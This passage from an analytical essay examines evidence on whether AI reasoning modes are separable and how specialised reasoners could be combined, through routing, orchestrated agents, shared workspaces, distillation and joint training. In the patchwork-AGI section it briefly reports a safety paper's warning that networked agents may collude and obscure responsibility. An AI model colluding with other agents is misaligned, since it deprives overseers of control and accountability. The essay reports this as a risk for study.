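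He also analysed four periods separately, using the same benchmarks without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the figures as a rise and fall. In the period with the 92% figure, all the major companies were training larger models on more data, so every skill improved together. The companies then began to specialise, and reasoning models arrived in the last period. If he is right, the modes are becoming more separate, which gives a combined system more to bring together.

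The evidence for the fall is weak, especially in the last period, which has only four models. With so few models, four unrelated benchmarks would by chance produce a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. The average correlation between benchmarks in that period was 0.43, but a single correlation of 0.43 measured on four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test and calls the result descriptive.

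The drop from 92% to 80% compares eight models from the earlier period with seven from the later one. Krakauer argues that the drop must be real, because models within a period are so close in age that general progress cannot explain why their scores correlate. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so general progress had about twice as long to push up the earlier correlations. By Krakauer's estimate, scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year. Scores on some benchmarks were also approaching the maximum, which leaves less variation to correlate.

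Two of his other results suggest little change. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Early models dominate this kind of running total, however, so it can hide a late decline. He also compared his components with those from randomly shuffled scores, a check known as parallel analysis. It confirmed the first component in all seven analyses where he could apply it and never confirmed a second.

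### What lies beneath the general factor

Krakauer then removed the first component from the scores and recalculated the correlations. Seven of the ten were now negative. He concludes that, once general ability is set aside, models gain some skills at the expense of others.

The minus signs are poor evidence for such a trade-off, because the method produces them automatically. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component. After it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores high on some must score low on others. If the remaining scores vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities. Krakauer found −0.24.

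The differences between the pairs are more informative. With the first component removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. Krakauer calls the two positive pairs a reasoning cluster and an execution cluster. The same pairs stand out when he removes the time trend instead, a method that doesn't force any correlations to be negative. GSM8K then correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval but at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond.

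These clusters don't match the three modes, because both contain mathematics. One groups hard competition problems with graduate science, and the other groups school arithmetic with programming. If the clusters are real, they separate difficult problems from routine procedures. They also may not be very stable. After Krakauer removed each period's own first component, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the period ending in March 2024 to 0.13 in the next.

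Larger studies also find one dominant factor but disagree about what underlies it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores for 96 configurations (each a model run at a particular level of effort) on 12 benchmarks. The first component captured 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. Both studies took their data from the same public leaderboard, so they are not fully independent.

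Zhu's sample is useful for judging Krakauer's last period because it is much larger and more recent. It shows no sign that the general factor has broken up, but it can't rule out some weakening. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop was −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect of release date could be zero or very large.

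Zhu also hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, while a prediction from three factors explained 81%. The three factors also gave better predictions on average for the remaining eight benchmarks. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Still, it suggests that models have some distinct strengths that parallel analysis is not sensitive enough to detect in a sample of this size.

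The number of factors also depends on analysis choices that have little to do with the models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 sets of difficult reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. He then rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom. On such a scale, if guessing plays no part, going from 90% to 95% correct counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. After rescaling, two large factors, with 41% and 37%, replaced the dominant one. But when Zhu rescaled scores in a similar way, the leading factor became stronger, so rescaling does not always split it.

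Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They assumed that the factors were uncorrelated and used a more generous rule for deciding how many to keep. Their mathematics benchmark shared a factor with a test of faithful summarization, and they interpret this factor as precision. The graduate science questions belonged to a different factor, whereas in Krakauer's data competition mathematics and graduate science were closely related. If mathematical reasoning were a distinct ability with clear boundaries, one would expect both studies to group mathematics with the same kinds of tests.

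### The modes that benchmark studies leave out

None of these studies tests the three-mode claim properly, because their benchmarks don't cover the three modes. Krakauer's five benchmarks include two on mathematics but no abstract puzzles or games. Zhu's cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions and professional work. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such studies need tests that cover most aspects of intelligence, and it attributes the conflicting results partly to tests that cover too few.

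Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a wider range of benchmarks, dozens in all, into one number per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is low when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, rises as the two become equal, and levels off near the maximum. Because the index assumes one dimension, it can't reveal separate abilities by itself, but it can show how well one dimension fits the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good fit.

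For the same post, Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis, which doesn't assume a single dimension. The first component explained only about half the variance, far less than in Krakauer's study of five benchmarks. All its weights were positive, including 0.28 for competition-style mathematics problems and 0.27 for Balrog, a collection of games. This is the closest these studies come to comparing mathematics with strategy, but the comparison is loose. Balrog's games test planning and exploration in a simulated world, and the player doesn't have to outguess a rational opponent.

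The scores probably look more closely related than they are, because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates based on similar models and because the benchmarks span a long period. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests that categories such as mathematics and programming matter little, but Epoch AI warns that sparse data collected over long periods raise all such correlations.

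Comparing people with language models suggests that abstract reasoning can exist without expert knowledge, and vice versa. Most people find the original ARC puzzles easy but do little better than chance on GPQA questions, while many language models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC. This pattern resembles the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for. However, it concerns the difference between solving unfamiliar puzzles and answering expert questions, so it is weaker evidence about whether abstract and mathematical reasoning are separate.

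### One ability or many priorities

Epoch AI's analysis also produced a second component, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming and similar work.

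The general factor has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to develop all of those abilities. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

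Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's progress in programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training material also supports this view. Neither observation is decisive. Material bought for one field might also help in others, and outsiders cannot see what a model would have scored without it. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by starting with one model, changing only the training, and measuring performance in areas the training left out.

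### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Maggie Huan and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, programming and following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in the other areas.

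Those models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so Huan and colleagues then trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. They fine-tuned some on worked solutions and trained others by reinforcement learning. The effect on other abilities depended on the method. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while the fine-tuned versions often lost some of their general abilities.

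Fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning can change a model in different ways. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem by method A 60% of the time, method B 39% of the time and method C 1% of the time, and all three give the right answer. Fine-tuning on a worked solution that uses C makes C more likely and A and B less likely. This changes the model a great deal without making it more accurate, and it can disturb other skills that depend on the same internal connections. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't favour C, because the model's own attempts already succeed. If B gave wrong answers, reinforcement learning would shift the model from B towards methods that work, and most of its existing habits would survive.

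Huan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the models' internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, which fits this explanation. This finding doesn't show that mathematics and other kinds of reasoning use the same components, because a training method might leave most of a model unchanged whether the skills share components or use separate ones.

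Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared transfer between fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting the behaviour of code, and questions about tables. The logic puzzles included ARC-type grid puzzles, so the experiment is directly relevant to how abstract and mathematical reasoning are related.

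The models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other areas, but they improved substantially at logic puzzles, code prediction and tables only when they trained on those areas. Cheng and colleagues connect this with the text models first learn from, which contains a great deal of mathematics, programming and science and much less of the other three.

On that explanation, the improvement in mathematics may not come from a shared ability. A model that has learned a lot of mathematics may use it badly, for instance by answering too quickly, and reinforcement learning on almost any problem might correct this. A model has less stored knowledge that it can apply to grid puzzles, so it has to learn more of the skill. The results therefore support treating abstract and mathematical reasoning as partly separate, since a developer who trains a model only on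 mathematics should not expect a comparable gain on abstract puzzles.

### Does playing games help with mathematics?

In *SPIRAL*, another 2025 paper, Bo Liu and colleagues tested whether strategic reasoning transfers to other kinds of reasoning. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by having it play simple games against continually updated versions of itself. The training contained no mathematics problems.

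One of the games was Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose a player with the queen faces a bet. The opponent was equally likely to be dealt the jack or the king. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three, the chance of a bluff is (1/3)/(1 + 1/3), or one in four. Calling costs one chip and can win the three already in the pot, so the average gain is 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. The player should call if the opponent bluffs more often than this and fold if the opponent bluffs less often.

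According to the June 2025 version of the paper, training on Kuhn poker alone improved the model's results by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games by expert players improved them less. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to patterns that appear in the model's written reasoning in both settings: breaking a problem into parts, working through cases one by one, and calculating expected values.

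Their explanation is plausible, as the poker example needs all three habits. But it also limits what the experiment can show about strategic reasoning, because working through cases is useful in mathematics even without an opponent. The specifically strategic part of the poker problem is estimating how often the opponent bluffs, which doesn't help with writing a proof. The transfer may therefore come from general working habits, like the shared executive processes that Kovacs and Conway propose in people.

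The gain is also hard to interpret because it came from a base model. Such a model has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained to answer questions carefully, so it has a lot of room for easy improvement. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to a model already trained to reason, it improved by only 2% on average. This suggests that games mostly teach something that other reasoning training also teaches. It would help to run the opposite experiment, training a model on mathematics and then testing it in games against unfamiliar opponents. If the model calculated better but predicted its opponents no better, mathematical and strategic reasoning would be separate in the respect that matters most.

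### How far the modes are separate

If the first premise is only about whether developers can build one mode to a high level without the others, single-purpose programs such as chess programs show that they can for at least some strategic games. Epoch AI also gives the example of AlphaGo, which could play only the board game Go.

In language models, training can raise mathematics scores much faster than scores on abstract puzzles, so the modes are not simply one ability. But no experiment described here has produced a language model that is excellent at one mode and very poor at the other two, and the general factor suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Three specialists made from language models would therefore have many skills in common, and combining them would add less than their separate scores suggest. The overlap could still be useful, because a strategic specialist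 that understands some mathematics can make better use of a mathematical specialist's results.

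## Ways of combining specialised reasoners in one system

Developers can combine specialised reasoners in five main ways. They can send each problem to one specialist, divide a problem among several specialists, or connect the specialists through a shared memory. They can also train one model to imitate all the specialists, or skip the specialists and train one model on every kind of problem. The designs differ most in how they handle a problem that needs several modes of reasoning at once.

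### A selector in front of the specialists

In the simplest design, a selector classifies each incoming problem and passes it to one specialist, whose answer becomes the system's answer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was an early example of a widely used product with a selector. Its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on factors such as how hard the request looked and whether the user had asked for careful thought. The two models differed in how long they worked on a problem, not in whether they were better at mathematics or strategy. GPT-5 therefore shows that a company can run a selector at scale, but it provides little evidence about combining different modes of reasoning.

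An invented example shows how much a selector can add. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, of which 300 are purely abstract, 300 purely mathematical, 300 purely strategic, and 100 mixed, needing all three modes. Each of three specialists solves 90% of the problems of its own type, 10% of each other pure type, and 5% of the mixed ones.

Each of the three specialists alone would solve 270 + 30 + 30 + 5 = 335 problems. A selector that picks the right specialist for 80% of the pure problems would solve 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them.

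| System | Pure problems solved (of 900) | Mixed problems solved (of 100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 330 | 5 | 335 |
| Selector that is right 80% of the time | 666 | 5 | 671 |
| Perfect selector | 810 | 5 | 815 |

The perfect selector more than doubles the total but leaves the success rate on mixed problems at 5%. Even if the selector could predict which specialist would succeed on each mixed problem, the system would solve at most 15 of them, and only if no two specialists solved the same one. The total of 815 is high mainly because the test contains few mixed problems. If half the problems were mixed, the same system would solve 450 + 25 = 475.

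The example also exaggerates the benefit for specialists made from language models, which tend to share many skills. If each specialist solved 70% of the problems of the other pure types instead of 10%, one specialist alone would solve 695 problems. A perfect selector would still solve 815, so it would solve only 120 more than the single specialist, instead of 480 more.

### Learning which specialist to trust

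A developer who doesn't know which specialist is best can have the selector learn from results. In the standard mathematical treatment, *N* specialists face *T* problems in sequence, and each specialist's answer to each problem has a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (completely wrong). All specialists start with the same weight, and for each problem the selector picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. After each problem, the selector uses the losses of all the specialists, including those it didn't pick, and multiplies each one's weight by e^(−*η* × loss). The number *η* sets how fast the selector reacts. If *η* is 0.5, a complete failure cuts a specialist's weight to about 61% of what it was.

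On average, this selector's total loss exceeds that of the best single specialist by at most (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8. The first term comes from the time taken to find the best specialist, and the second from overreacting to chance results. Making the selector react faster shrinks the first term but increases the second. Setting *η* to √(8 ln *N*/*T*) makes them equal and gives a bound of √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

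With three specialists and 1,000 problems, the bound is √(500 × 1.099), or about 23, so the selector will on average fail on at most about 23 more problems than the best specialist. Because the bound grows with the square root of *T*, the excess per problem approaches zero as *T* increases.

That is a good guarantee, but it is relative to the best single specialist, which solves only 335 problems in the example. The selector is therefore guaranteed to solve only about 312, far fewer than the 815 that a perfect selector solves. A selector that is given each problem's type does much better by keeping separate weights for each type. On average, it falls short of the perfect selector by at most about 13 problems on each pure type and 7 on the mixed problems, or 46 altogether, so it solves at least 769.

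The bound doesn't guarantee that the selector will solve any problem that no specialist solves. Suppose all three specialists fail on all 100 mixed problems. The best specialist then has a loss of 100, and the selector satisfies the bound whatever it does, because each problem adds at most 1 to its loss. In the example, each specialist solves five of the mixed problems, so a selector that solves none has a loss only 5 higher than the best specialist's, which is within the allowance of 7.

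Averaging the specialists' answers can give a more accurate result than any single specialist does. If the right number is 40 and two specialists answer 30 and 50, the average is right. This works for estimates, including estimates of what other players will do, but it can't turn two wrong proofs into a correct one.

### A group of agents that divides the task

To solve a mixed problem without a specialist in mixed problems, a system has to break it up. In this design an orchestrator, itself usually a language model, receives the task, splits it into parts, sends each part to a suitable agent and assembles the results. (An agent here is an AI system that can carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine.)

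Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that individually fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines everything into a summary.

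Tomašev and colleagues give mostly economic reasons for expecting patchwork AGI, in which general abilities arise from a network of specialised agents. The strongest general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and demand grows for systems to coordinate them. The agents need common communication standards to discover one another's skills and exchange results. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general abilities will arrive later, if at all. Agents may not need a central orchestrator, since they could find or buy the skills they lack. Human experts could also supply a few missing skills, but Tomašev and colleagues count such a network as patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents still set the objectives.

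In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing large general models with "societies" of small models, each expert in one field and trained on an explicit body of structured knowledge, such as a legal ontology or a formal language for mathematics. To evaluate a new drug, for example, a small general model would split the question and send parts of it to a legal model and a biochemical model. Those two models would then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues expect a growing library of such models to approach the breadth of AGI. They also expect this approach to save a lot of energy, because only the relevant models run on each question.

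Under favourable assumptions, dividing the work greatly improves the results in the invented test. Suppose every mixed problem splits cleanly into an abstract, a mathematical and a strategic part, and the specialists solve each part 90% of the time. If the orchestrator always finds the right split and no information gets lost, the group solves 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the mixed problems, compared with 5% for a selector. If the orchestrator finds the right split only half the time and otherwise fails, the group solves about 36%. Problems with more parts are harder to solve this way. With ten parts at 90% each, the group succeeds only 35% of the time unless somebody catches and corrects the errors along the way.

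The assumption that problems split cleanly between specialists is doubtful. In the guessing game with a secret fraction, an orchestrator could give the fraction, the arithmetic and the prediction to three specialists in turn. But the prediction also depends on how hard the fraction was to spot, and the abstract specialist's answer, "one half", doesn't include that information. The orchestrator would have to request it separately, which requires already understanding how the three modes affect each other in this problem. That understanding is much of what the combination was supposed to provide. Belova and colleagues' idea that a lightweight model could coordinate the experts therefore seems optimistic for mixed problems, though it may work for questions that divide along familiar professional lines.

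Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better orchestrator could turn a network into a patchwork AGI quite suddenly, with no change in the agents. They also warn that agents may fail to coordinate, or may collude, and that nobody may be able to trace responsibility for a mistake. They would identify patchwork AGI by looking for networks that routinely solve tasks beyond any single member, across a wide enough range of cognitive abilities. Whether such a network would count as one general intelligence is a further question. Both papers describe a possible future, and neither demonstrates a network with this range.

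### A shared memory or workspace

Specialists can also communicate through a shared memory. Each specialist posts partial results as it works, and the others use any that are helpful. The orchestrator then no longer has to work out in advance how to divide the problem, which is its hardest task.

Ben Goertzel calls the hoped-for benefit cognitive synergy. He argues that a general mind needs several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, for skills and for past events, each with its own learning process. Each process eventually faces far more possibilities than it can search, and synergy means that the other processes then narrow the search. Suppose a system needs a formula for the sum of the first *n* odd numbers. A process that constructs proofs can't search every formula for one worth proving, but a process that looks for patterns can detect that the first few totals are square numbers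 and suggest *n*², which gives the proof process a definite target. If the proof fails, the failure prompts the pattern-finding process to make a different guess.

Processes that share a memory need a common format. A prover that reads only algebra can't use a guess that a pattern finder has stored as a picture. The processes also need some protection against errors, since one wrong entry in the memory can mislead all of them at once. Cognitive synergy is a hypothesis about what general intelligence requires, and it does not guarantee that specialists built separately would help each other when connected.

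Language models may develop a kind of shared workspace without anyone designing it. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's many specialised processors work largely in isolation, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same function in Anthropic's Claude models, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences.

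Their method uses the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at each point in a text. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change in those numbers, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to use the word then or later. This let them identify which words were active inside the model and swap one for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one model had "spider" active internally, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

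The most relevant experiment tested whether many different operations read the same representation. For example, the researchers asked a model for the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same internal replacement of "France" with "China" for each question. If all the operations read from a shared workspace, every answer should change to the one for China, and in this example they all did. But across 16 kinds of question and 192 trials, the expected new answer became the model's top choice in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the replacement raised this to 101 trials, or 53%.

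Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly active. Country names worked best and number words worst. The model may compute with small numbers outside the workspace, or the method may represent numbers badly. Which explanation is right matters for combining the three modes, because other kinds of reasoning could use mathematical results only if those results passed through the workspace. Some evidence suggests they can. When a model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the workspace in the right order before the answer, 49.

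Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active words at each point in the text. In the strongest version of the test, the model's accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, but its ability to answer multiple-choice questions or judge whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. The model also coped much better with arithmetic word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The written text apparently serves as a second shared memory, which is useful because the internal one typically holds only about 25 concepts at a time.

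These results show that one network can make a piece of information available to many of its own operations, which a selector cannot do for separate specialists. But the researchers report that they did not find distinct, self-contained modules that take turns writing to the workspace. The workspace arose in models trained as a whole, so the finding doesn't show that a developer could produce one by connecting an abstract, a mathematical and a strategic specialist.

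### Specialists distilled into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate others, its teachers. Here the teachers are the specialists, which the developer can discard after training. A student that copied all three specialists perfectly would solve 810 of the 900 pure problems in the invented test, as many as the perfect selector, and it would not need a selector when people use it.

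*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to combine specialists in a single model. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of one base model as specialists in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tasks for agents, programming by agents, and search by agents. They then trained the final model on solutions written by the specialists. This model was only marginally worse than the specialists in their own areas, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

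A student that learns from finished solutions sees only the situations its teachers got into, so its own mistakes put it in unfamiliar situations. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers. At each step, the teacher supplies its own probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The distance between them is usually measured as the sum, over all tokens, of *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the student's probability and *q* the teacher's, and it is zero when the two agree. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

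Xiaomi used this method for a model released as MiMo-V2-Flash, with specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best available teacher on 12 benchmarks. These are five of them:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
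| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student outperformed the best teacher on eight of the 12. On BrowseComp, however, it gained less than a third of the available improvement. In creative writing the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, so the student lost part of an ability it already had. These results contradict the report's conclusion that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area.

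Other developers have adopted the approach with more teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student with more than ten teachers, and says that this kind of distillation completely replaced the stage in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had learned several areas together by reinforcement learning. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve. None of these teams set out to combine abstract, mathematical and strategic reasoning. Their specialists cover the work that customers pay for, and the areas DeepSeek and Xiaomi list do not include games against opponents.

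Near-perfect imitation on some problems can also hide losses on others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained student and teacher models that all started from Qwen3-8B. On fairly easy mathematics benchmarks, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 points lower on average than Qwen3-8B.

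The teachers had lost even more on the harder problems, 11.4 points, so the students might have copied the teachers' weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a larger teacher that was better at those problems than the students' starting model. The students still scored 3 points below the starting model. The narrow training problems seem at least partly responsible, because replacing a tenth of the easiest set with more varied mathematics produced a student that beat the starting model on all five benchmarks. A student can therefore match a specialist on the specialist's own test without acquiring everything the specialist can do. In the same study, students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher on tasks that combined separately taught skills.

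Mixed problems may cause trouble because developers still need a selector during training to decide which teacher scores each answer. In the system that the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes, each training problem carries a label from its source dataset, and the label determines the teacher. A problem that needs both mathematics and strategy is therefore assigned to only one of the two relevant teachers, and the student learns nothing from the other about that problem. The student might still learn to use the skills together because, unlike a selector, it holds them all in a single network.

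This kind of distillation also requires the teachers and the student to split text into the same tokens. Developers usually ensure this by building them all from one base model. A chess program that outputs moves and evaluations can't supply probabilities for the next token, so the strongest strategic specialists can't serve as teachers in this way. They could still generate games or commented positions for a student to learn from, much as the DeepSeek-V3.2 specialists generated written solutions.

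A method that takes less computation is to combine the specialists' weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If all the specialists started from one model, a developer can record how training changed each specialist's weights and add part of the combined changes to the original model, but the changes may interfere with each other. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses both methods in turn. It first merges specialists in areas such as science, reading text in images and operating a computer, each of which was the strongest in its own area but weaker in the others. The merged model then becomes the student, with the original specialists as its teachers.

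### One model trained on every mode

The last design uses no specialists. Developers train a single model on a mix of problems of every type. DeepSeek's developers did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 in a stage after distillation, combining reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in one round of reinforcement learning. They preferred this to training on one area after another because a model that moves on to a new area often loses some of what it learned in the previous one.

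Training on a mix of problems doesn't entirely remove the conflict between skills. The skills share weights, so a change that improves proofs can make answers to simple requests worse. The MiMo-V2-Flash report calls this the "see-saw" effect. The MNN-Pocket report gives two reasons for training specialists separately before combining them: different areas may require competing changes to the same weights, and training on the areas in sequence makes the result depend on their order.

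Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) compared several of these designs directly in *Open-MOPD*. They started with one small language model of 3 billion weights and trained specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each score in the table is an average over the three areas, and the last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each system kept.

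| System | Average score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.67 | 0% |
| Distillation, basic version | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Joint reinforcement learning on all three areas | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Merged weights (better of two methods) | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Distillation, balanced version | 31.24 | 83.4% |
| Three specialists with a perfect selector | 32.35 | 100% |

Every method of producing a single model lost some performance compared with three specialists and a perfect selector. The basic version of distillation did worse than joint training, but it improved greatly once Gao and colleagues corrected an imbalance in the training. Instruction-following problems made up 20% of the training set but supplied only about 1% of the tokens from which the student learned, because their answers are short. The corrected version gave these problems a larger share, moved effort towards whichever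 area was furthest behind its teacher, and updated the training signal as the student changed.

The balanced version beat the basic one in all three areas, which suggests that the skills are not hard to combine in principle. If they conflicted, rebalancing would mostly have moved losses from one area to another. Direct disagreement between the teachers did not appear to be the main problem. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the comparison may favour distillation, since similar corrections might also improve joint training. Wang and colleagues, who likewise did little to tune joint training, found that it lowered scores on hard mathematics by 15.7 points, compared with 11.2 for distillation from several teachers.

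Joint training can also fail to develop one of the three modes. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other areas did not substantially improve performance on logic puzzles, so a developer who wants all three modes probably has to supply problems for each. This is harder for strategy, because the right choice depends on the opponents, and a model that trains only against copies of itself may not learn to predict people.

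The perfect selector comes first in Gao and colleagues' comparison partly because every benchmark belongs to one area and is labelled with it. Mixed problems would have no correct label, so the selector could lose its lead on them. Joint training could have an advantage there, because developers can train on mixed problems and reward correct final answers without deciding which mode each problem belongs to. They would first need enough mixed problems with checkable answers.

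## Whether having each mode brings the ability to use them together

The argument's second premise is that a system containing all three modes can use them jointly. An invented sale shows how much that requires.

### A sale that needs all three modes

A newcomer to a market watches several sales, and nobody explains the rules. Three buyers sit in separate booths, each with a button, while a display shows a price that falls steadily from 100. The first buyer to press ends the sale and pays the displayed price for the goods. The newcomer then takes over a booth. The next item is worth 90 to them, and they have to decide when to press.

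The first, abstract step is to recognize that the falling-price sale has the same structure as a sealed-bid first-price auction, in which buyers hand in written bids and the highest bidder pays what they bid. During the falling-price sale, a buyer learns only that nobody has pressed yet, so each buyer can settle on a number in advance. The buyer with the highest number wins and pays it.

The next step is mathematical. Suppose each rival's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others, and both rivals bid two thirds of their values. Their bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 66.7. A bid of *x* in that range beats one rival with probability *x*/66.7 and both with probability (*x*/66.7)². A newcomer with value *v* therefore gains (*v* − *x*)(*x*/66.7)² on average. This is largest when 2*vx* − 3*x*² = 0, which gives *x* = 2*v*/3. Bidding two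 thirds of one's value is the best reply to rivals who do the same, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The newcomer should therefore bid 60.

The newcomer still has to judge whether the rivals will play this equilibrium. If both rivals bid only half their values, neither will bid more than 50. A bid just above 50 is then sure to win and gains almost 40, compared with 30 for a bid of 60. If one rival has not understood the sale and never presses, the newcomer has only one competitor and should bid 45.

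A system could give these steps to three specialists in turn, but a later step can overturn an earlier one. Suppose a buyer in one of the earlier sales pressed at 80. In the equilibrium nobody bids more than 66.7, so the newcomer has made a mistake somewhere. The rivals may be bidding too much, the item may be worth more than 100 to some of them, or the newcomer may have missed a rule, such as a refund after the sale. Each explanation implies a different bid. To choose between them, the newcomer has to reconsider the rule, the calculation and the rivals together.

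### How errors accumulate

Even without such revisions, the system has to get every step right and pass each result on correctly. If three parts and two hand-overs each succeed 90% of the time, and failures are independent, they all succeed 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Each would have to be about 98% reliable for an overall success rate of 90%. The overall rate is higher if the parts and hand-overs tend to fail on the same problems. If all five fail on the same tenth of the problems, it is 90%.

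Checking and retrying can help a great deal. Suppose the system retries a step once if a checker rejects the result. If the checker catches a share *c* of the errors but also rejects a share *f* of the correct results, the reliability of one step changes from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.09(*c* − *f*).

| Checker | One step | All five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 10% of correct results | 93.6% | 72% |
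| Catches half the errors, rejects no correct results | 94.5% | 75% |
| Perfect | 99% | 95% |

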